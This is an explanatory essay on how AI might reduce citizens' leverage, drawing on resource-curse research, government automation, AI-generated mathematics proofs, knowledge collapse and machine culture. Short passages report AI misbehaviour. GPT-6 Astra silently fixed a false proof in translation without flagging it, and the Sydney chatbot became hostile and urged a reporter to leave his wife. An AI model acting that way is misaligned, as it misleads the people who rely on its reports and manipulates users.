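Nigeria and Norway differ in many ways besides oil, so researchers who compare them statistically can mistake the effect of one of those differences for the effect of oil. They can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

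Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred a challenge on this in 2011. They collected data going back to 1800, compared countries with their own past and found no evidence that resources hinder democracy. They also followed 53 states that relied on resources and concluded that 45 had benefited or come to no harm.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years up to the 1970s but wrong about the years since. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil states.

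Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the profits began to reach the rulers. Andersen and Ross also object to the finding about the 53 states. Many of these states had become more democratic over time, but so had most of the world, and states without oil had moved further towards democracy. They argue that the 53 should therefore be compared with states without oil.

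Lall (2017) used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data and found a negative effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's analysis, but only after the nationalisations, which supports this account. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for earlier democratic institutions. This suggests that those institutions explain some of what others have blamed on oil.

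If oil money weakens citizens, countries should become more democratic when they lose it. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests and competitive elections became more common. Other events that coincided with the peaks might explain the rise, though scores had not been rising beforehand. The countries remained much less democratic than those that had never depended on oil.

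Researchers still disagree about the curse as a whole. Ross (2015) reviewed the literature and found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a political curse exists, but also find substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that politics in Guyana, which recently discovered an enormous amount of oil, had not changed in the way the theory predicts.

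### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil money does not always leave people poor, even under a dictator. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, and each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

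Writers on AI sometimes miss this difference. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with Oman's record.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of the Gulf mainly to rulers' fear of revolt. If they are right, Omanis did well because their ruler had reason to fear a revolt, and a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might fear one less. Drago and Laine make this point, and add that a ruler who gives benefits to prevent a revolt can withdraw them once the danger has passed.

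Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than 1.7 trillion dollars, over 300,000 for each resident, and its citizens have kept their political power. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. It also still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and people still staff its ministries and army. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large oil income, but not whether they would survive if the state no longer needed its people for anything.

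### How far the comparison carries over

In some respects AI could weaken citizens more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells, run the ministries and put down unrest, and AI might eventually do all of this. Oil also runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and train workers for them. A state that lived on income from AI would not have this reason to develop its workforce.

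The comparison is weaker in other respects. A government can seize oil because it stays in the ground, but Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies can move their profits by transferring ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries, which leaves the state where the customers live with little to tax. Most countries might then resemble the oil producers of the 1950s, when foreign companies kept the profits. Their governments would still need taxpayers, who would have less money to pay in tax.

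Even a government that successfully taxed a few AI companies would need them to stay, invest and keep the government's systems running, whereas an oil ministry can sell its own crude abroad. The government might become very responsive to the companies' owners, which would be a form of power concentration.

The oil findings also come mostly from poorer countries and dictatorships, while many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, a rich democracy. On Ross's estimates, oil revenue should do little harm to a rich democracy. AI revenue would probably help existing autocrats stay in power, but endanger established democracies mainly if AI also replaced officials and soldiers. Oil states provide no evidence about the effects of such a replacement, because none has gone through it.

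### Who decides when governments use AI

Governments have so far handed over much less than some of their announcements suggest. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the program, so in law a person held the office. The government did not explain at the time how people would supervise Diella's decisions. Whoever chooses the criteria and data for a program that ranks bids strongly influences who wins, and a bidder may find it harder to question those choices than to question a minister.

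The United Arab Emirates has gone further in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to draft laws, monitor their effects and suggest amendments, which the government expected to speed up legislation by up to 70 per cent. It later announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The country's rulers still approve every federal law. The Federal National Council, half of whose 40 members are elected by a restricted electorate, can only advise. Since voters already had no power to reject a law, the people whose work the system may replace are legal drafters and advisers. If drafts arrive faster than the rulers' staff can read them, the rulers' approval may mean as little as that of the hurried loan officers in the previous section.

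Courts have generally insisted that judges must decide cases themselves. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to base a sentence on them alone. Loomis could not examine how the program weighed his answers, because its developer treated this as a trade secret. China's Supreme People's Court told judges in 2022 that AI could assist them but must not decide cases for them. Such rules keep the decision formally with a judge, but they can't determine how much a high score influences a judge who would have to explain a lenient sentence if the defendant offended again.

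Benefits offices provide a clearer case of software taking over decisions from people in practice. From 2015 Australia ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax records. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch as a likely overpayment. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it replaced checks that officials had made, and people who received a demand had to prove that they owed nothing. The department still held the legal power to raise a debt. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 720 million Australian dollars to some 370,000 people.

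In war, lives can depend on the gap between formal and practical control. A United States defence directive, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each target. In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, often checking only that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts an officer made the final decision, but the accounts differ on whether the officer had time to consider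 it properly.

### What pulls states on and what holds them back

Rivalry pushes governments to hand work to machines most strongly in war. In Ukraine, for example, jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so both sides have a reason to let drones find targets by themselves. Cost matters more in a benefits office or tax authority, which has millions of cases and a limited budget. The obedience of machines appeals most to leaders who distrust their own officials, who are often the leaders citizens most need officials to resist.

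Courts can reverse a handover, as they helped to do in Australia, but that took about four years. A court can act only if somebody brings a case and judges remain independent. Elections are a less precise check. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk-scoring program to select some of the claims for scrutiny. Two months later, in an election where voters had many other issues to consider, the prime minister's party won and he stayed in office.

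A government also needs most people to pay taxes and follow rules without being forced to, since it cannot watch everyone. If people regard a machine's decisions as illegitimate, they may stop cooperating, which gives even an unelected government a reason to keep human judges and ministers in visible roles. But this reason weakens as monitoring gets cheaper, and a government can also maintain cooperation by keeping humans in those roles while machines do the work.

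AI could also give citizens more influence. Few people can read a 300-page bill, but a program could explain how it would affect a particular household, draft an objection or help a claimant appeal against a refused benefit. Officials could use similar programs to read every response to a public consultation. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested an AI system that read the opinions of people in small groups who disagreed about British political questions, then wrote statements that the whole group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

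That result shows that AI can help people work out what they jointly want, but not that a government would act on it. People who could once threaten to strike or withhold taxes might be able to state their demands well but have no way to make anyone respond. Drago and Laine favour technology and policies that bring institutions closer to the people they serve, but they don't expect such reforms to last if governments don't otherwise need those people. They therefore also want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. They acknowledge that putting powerful tools in many hands makes it easier for someone to cause havoc, and that the fear of havoc gives governments a reason to centralise control again.

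## Knowledge: who finds it, checks it and learns it

A citizen who asks a program what a bill means has to trust the answer or find someone who can check it. People are often in the same position with doctors, lawyers and engineers, but those experts can check one another. If the experts came to rely on the same programs as everyone else, everyone would find it much harder to tell a good answer from a bad one.

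A society maintains its knowledge through four functions: producing claims, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure; checking them, perhaps by repeating a trial or reading a proof; storing them where others can find and correct them; and teaching them to people who can use and extend them.

Machines can take over each function separately. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could have worked through by hand. But people devised the argument, stored it in journals and taught it to students. A drug company could do the reverse and have software suggest compounds for its chemists to test. After the last human expert in a subject had retired, a society could even use machines to produce, check and store knowledge that no person had.

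### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only what it judged significant, so these figures don't show how often the model failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too.

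Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the problems. A few were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer a question from Scientific American about this. If the suspicion is right, the model had begun to set research goals as well as do the research.

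OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

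According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about a third of the results came with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. By late November OpenAI's repository put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results. Sutherland expects most of the others to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Checking those by hand will take far longer than producing them did. An expert who needed two weeks for each of the 372 families would take about 14 years. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

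Experts have had very different experiences of reading the proofs. One manuscript claimed to prove a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had worked through the argument within two weeks and found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. It helped that the proof used techniques two of them had helped to develop, and that a person had edited the text to make it more readable.

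Another manuscript claimed to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method is likely to improve even slightly on known approximations. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), reports her first reactions. She said the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She found its central construction new and bizarre, and had to ask another OpenAI model to assemble its main claims from passages scattered through the text. The proof had passed a computer check, but Aaronson wrote on 7 October that apparently no human yet understood this proof or almost any of the others.

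### What a machine-checked proof gives a reader

Most of the formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which each step of an argument must follow from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

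Formalising proofs by machine can be more reliable than having people read them. In November the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. No person had fully understood it. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, and independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with its work. Formalisation is also getting faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company said they could do it in 30 hours.

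The most striking case so far is the Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified it as correct after running it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has since shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would still fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page.

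Mathematicians can use such a proof without understanding it. For example, many published theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and a proof of it would remove the need for that assumption. But someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to know why it works, and they can't learn that from the checkers' verdict.

A reader also has to know that the formal statement means what people think it means. If a programmer mistypes a definition so that no number satisfies it, any claim about all such numbers is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Somebody therefore has to compare the statement with the original question, although this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

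Even that comparison can lead to a dispute. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and said they were satisfied, though they did "not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page text, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that, under the official description of the problem, the weak kind of existence OpenAI had proved counts only if the prover also establishes further properties. A proof checker cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the theorem solves the official problem.

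A formal proof may also differ from the written one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, because the left-hand side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor can be negative in that range. They wrote a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 the original expression is 1, while the false version gives −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to translate the false proof into Lean, it corrected the factors without flagging the error and returned a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was sound.

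Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. For example, the paper bounds a function by using four extra derivatives, whereas the closest Lean result needs five and is proved differently. They say the Lean code is no evidence that the paper is right, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians who want to learn from the paper therefore still have to check it themselves.

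### Research that no program can check

Most fields have no automatic checker like Lean. A computer can confirm that a program runs or that a statistical test was calculated correctly, but whether an experiment answers an interesting question is a matter of judgement. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

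Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge a machine's attempt at their own project harshly. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Mathematicians can accept a proof from a model they don't trust, because Lean will reject an invalid one. Experts have to assess an AI agent's answer to an open question in machine learning, so people are likely to keep checking such answers for longer than they check proofs, if there are enough experts.

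### Where the answers are kept

When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, everyone with the same problem can find the answer later, and others can correct it. An AI model's answer to the same question usually stays in a private conversation.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow. It compares the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, whose questions early versions of ChatGPT answered poorly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to those sites. Posts by experienced and inexperienced users declined about equally, and the votes that posts received didn't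 change noticeably, so the loss wasn't confined to trivial questions.

The total number of questions has fallen much further, from about 109,000 in November 2022 to about 26,000 in December 2024, but not all of that fall is due to AI. The site had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT. Its volunteers had already answered the most common questions, moderators closed many new ones as duplicates, and some newcomers found the site unfriendly. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen found that programmers' forums on Reddit did not show the same decline after ChatGPT appeared. They suggest that people stay on a forum when they value the company as well as the answers.

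Wikipedia's losses are smaller and harder to measure. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own text, and younger people's preference for video and social media. The foundation had only just discovered that some apparently human visitors were bots, so its figures depend on how well it can tell the two apart.

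A reader who never visits Wikipedia may be just as well informed, but can't notice an error there and fix it. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) found some sign of this. Among newly created popular articles, those resembling what ChatGPT could write lost more views and edits than the others.

Researchers may also start to keep their best ideas to themselves. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI's announcement, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Willison (2026) reproduces a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve the problem first, and that researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions. A month later, three computer scientists who had heard rumours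 of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture rushed to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Other researchers might respond to the same threat by publishing less.

Private companies could end up holding much of the record of what people ask, try and get wrong. The companies can use this record to train better models, but students and rival researchers may never see it.

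### Why people stop learning what machines will do

Learning a skill is an investment that pays off over many years, so it depends on what people expect. Suppose a course of training costs 60,000 dollars and raises a person's pay by 10,000 dollars a year. If the chance that machines take over the work is q in any year, the skill lasts 1/q years on average, and the training is worth

10,000 / q dollars,

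ignoring interest. If q is 5 per cent, the training is worth 200,000 dollars. If people come to believe that q is 20 per cent, it is worth only 50,000, and they will do better to learn something else, though no machine can yet do the job.

Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Employers make the same calculation when deciding whether to train junior staff, and they may spend the money they save on AI systems. Expecting automation can therefore help bring it about, because less training leaves fewer skilled people to hire a few years later, which gives employers another reason to automate.

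Predictions that machines will replace experts can be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them, and nearly a decade later American hospitals were still competing to hire them. If hospitals had followed his advice, there would have been a serious shortage of radiologists and no machine ready to replace them.

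Young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, but it could equally reflect what AI can do now. Either way, a shortage of beginners would later become a shortage of experts, because people mostly learn to judge difficult work by doing easier work first.

### Skills that fade with use of AI

People who already have a skill may lose it if a machine does part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

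Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

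| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

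Other changes might explain the drop. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired. He also doubted that three months could undo so many years of practice. In most randomised trials such software raises the detection rate, but here doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Something besides a loss of unaided skill had probably changed, perhaps the mix of patients or the time available for each.

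The study therefore gives a reason to look for deskilling but doesn't establish that it happens. If the effect is real, it matters most where a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes, because using the software would weaken their ability to catch them.

### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), Andrew Peterson modelled what might happen to a community that gets its knowledge from AI. He represents all knowledge of a subject as a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with familiar ideas near the centre and unusual ones, such as an obscure school of thought, in the tails.

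Each person in the model chooses between two ways of learning. One, such as going through archives, draws from the whole distribution at full cost. The other uses AI, which is cheaper but draws only from the middle. If c is the full cost, d the discount on AI, and b the extra benefit a person expects from the wider range, the person goes to the archives only if

b > d × c.

If searching the archives costs 100 and using AI costs 20 per cent less, anyone who expects less than 20 in extra benefit from the archives will use AI. What people find becomes the community's public knowledge. They can see how much others have benefited from each method and adjust their expectations, so more people use the archives if unusual ideas turn out to be valuable.

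Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It has a simple form when everyone uses AI. If the AI covers a share m of the true distribution and omits the rest, the distance is

√(1 − √m).

If an AI omits everything more than two standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, it covers about 95 per cent of the curve, and the distance is 0.15. If it omits everything beyond one standard deviation, it covers 68 per cent, and the distance is 0.42.

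In Peterson's simulations, some people keep using the archives, and the outcome depends on the size of the discount on AI-generated content. With his standard settings, a 20 per cent discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount. The gap is wider if each generation assumes that its predecessors knew all there is to know. People then see less reason to search for unusual ideas, because they underestimate how many there are.

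The model depends on the assumption that AI draws from the middle. This describes much of what people get when they ask a chatbot an ordinary question. But it fits poorly with the construction that baffled Moshkovitz, which was further from the middle than anything experts in her field had tried. Users can also ask an AI for unusual views, if they know such views exist.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion without that assumption in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who study their own situation also add a little to the general knowledge. For example, a farmer who works out why a field is failing may learn something useful about the region's soil.

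Suppose the study costs the farmer 20, brings the farmer a benefit of 50 and is worth 1 to each of 40 neighbours. Without AI, the farmer does it. If an AI system gives advice on the field that is worth 40, the study adds only 10, so the farmer skips it. The neighbours then lose 40 in total. Each farmer still gets good advice, but the stock of general knowledge shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts to learn. People are best off with advice of intermediate accuracy, although better ways of pooling what they learn always help.

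This model assumes that general knowledge comes only from people, which the autumn's mathematical results make harder to accept. If machines can produce general knowledge as well as advice, the total amount of general knowledge need not shrink, but there would be less that people understand and could use to question the advice.

### Why people may go on learning

People still study chess nearly 30 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, and ambitious players train with programs that no human can beat. In the board game Go, people have improved by learning from machines. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that the players chose better and more original moves after programs overtook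 humans in 2016.

These examples show that people will learn something difficult for pleasure or prestige even after machines surpass them at it. But chess tournaments ban computer help, so human players compete only against each other. A hospital or an engineering firm has no reason to protect its staff from competition with machines. Enthusiasts might keep studying a subject as a pastime but be too few or too poorly placed to check what machines do with it.

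AI tutors could make learning easier for everyone else, which would offset some of the lost incentive. In a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class built around group exercises, and in less time. The tutor's design seems to matter a great deal. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm to exam results. But students who only want to finish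 an exercise may prefer a chatbot that gives them the answers.

Human thinkers might also stay useful because they think differently from machines. Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to culture that builds up over generations. He describes the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia in 1861, whose members were intelligent and well equipped. They copied Aboriginal people in grinding the seeds of the nardoo plant for food, but they didn't know to roast the seeds first, as the local people had taught one another to do. The food probably hastened their deaths.

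Levy applies this to research. Scientists look harder for evidence for their own theories than against them, but their rivals have the opposite bias, so a group that disagrees can get closer to the truth than any of its members. He concludes that AI systems would do better with people among them, so they would have reason to keep people alive and in good enough conditions to continue doing research. People could also keep up by using the machines' discoveries. Moshkovitz complained about the paper but told Aaronson that there was a lot to learn from it.

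Today's AI models often make similar mistakes, which supports Levy's case for now. But he concedes that machines might simulate diversity well enough to make real diversity unnecessary, and that people will be more useful as critics if they don't fall too far behind the machines. A mathematician who needs an AI model's help to read a proof is poorly placed to catch an error that the same model would miss.

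His argument is also about what would benefit research as a whole, but someone has to pay each researcher. A company will hire a human dissenter only if the errors that person catches are worth more than the salary, and more than the errors it could catch by buying a second AI model from a rival developer. Even if some people are worth hiring on those terms, research might need only a few thousand of them, and their usefulness would give nobody a reason to teach everyone else.

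## Culture: who makes it and who selects it

Much of what people learn from one another, such as funeral customs, can't be checked the way software like Lean checks a mathematical proof. Children pick up songs, jokes, table manners and ideas about how to treat a stranger, mostly without anyone deciding to teach them. A custom lasts if enough people keep it and pass it on, so machines can change a culture by making new songs, jokes or customs, passing them on, or influencing which ones people adopt.

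### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from others. It describes cultural evolution in terms of three properties. Variation means that different versions of a practice exist, such as several tunes for one lullaby. Transmission means that people pass versions on to others, often with mistakes. Selection means that some versions become more common because more people adopt them, as might happen if one tune is easier to sing.

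Machines now take part in all three. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised the champion Lee Sedol. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, studied no human games and became superhuman by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Professionals then took up some of the programs' ideas. Image generators add variety in another way, by recombining what people have already made, as when DALL·E, an early one, produced an armchair in the shape of an avocado.

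A chatbot that explains a recipe or helps with homework transmits culture, as a grandparent or teacher would. People have used such models to revive nearly extinct languages. But models also alter what they pass on. Many describe a nurse as a woman by default, and a model that polishes text from a community whose writing was rare in its training data may remove what made the text distinctive.

Machines were selecting culture before chatbots existed. Recommender systems choose which songs, videos and people a user comes across. For example, if two customers have bought the same films and albums, the system may recommend a book that one liked to the other. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the "who to follow" suggestions on Twitter, now X, helped the most popular accounts most. People also select among machines. Developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, and users choose between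 rival products.

### Customs that need living people

Kulveit and colleagues use this framework to argue that culture has so far had a built-in limit on how harmful its lasting customs could be. Some practices spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit a weakness or because someone enforces them, but both kinds have needed living people to carry them. A practice that badly damaged a community therefore tended to disappear when the community lost out to its neighbours.

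The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have sex, are a mild example. They could grow only by conversion and adoption. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have a handful today.

Suppose H people keep a custom. Each brings in b new people a year on average, and a share d die or give it up. If machines recruit another a people a year, the yearly change in H is

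(b − d) × H + a.

Without machines, a is zero, and the custom dies out if d is larger than b. If b is 0.02 and d is 0.10, a following of 10,000 shrinks to about 1,900 in 20 years. With machines, the following settles at a / (d − b), which is 50,000 if they recruit 4,000 people a year. The custom harms each follower as much as before, but it no longer depends on followers surviving long enough to recruit others. In Kulveit and colleagues' extreme case, machines also become the audience, and the custom needs no people.

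They also expect machines to speed up cultural change. People took years to learn to distrust spam and to recognise that social media could be addictive. A program that tests thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory might find a persuasive one long before people learn to resist it.

But the old limit never gave much protection. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for most of a thousand years without destroying the communities that practised it. It ended largely because reformers campaigned against it and governments banned it. If deliberate opposition has done more than natural limits to end harmful customs, what matters is whether people will still be able to organise it. The machines in the example also have to run on somebody's computers. A sect or government that pays for this can stop paying, and a court can order it to, unless the machines have come to earn enough to cover their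 own costs.

### Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues describe an early case of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, argued about its identity and became emotional or hostile with some users. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and developers included the text in the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

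The case shows that a personality can pass from one AI model to another through public writing without anyone intending it, but not that it could have spread without people. Users shared the conversations because they were funny or alarming, and reporters covered them for the same reason. A model can also imitate Sherlock Holmes after a few lines of prompting, because people have written so much about him. When companies disliked the result, they suppressed it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say the harm was small.

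### Music that few people play

Streaming services record both uploads and plays, so they offer a good test of whether machine-made culture finds an audience. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that these make up more than half of new tracks on peak days. The share was 18 per cent in June 2025 and 44 per cent in April 2026, according to VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays.

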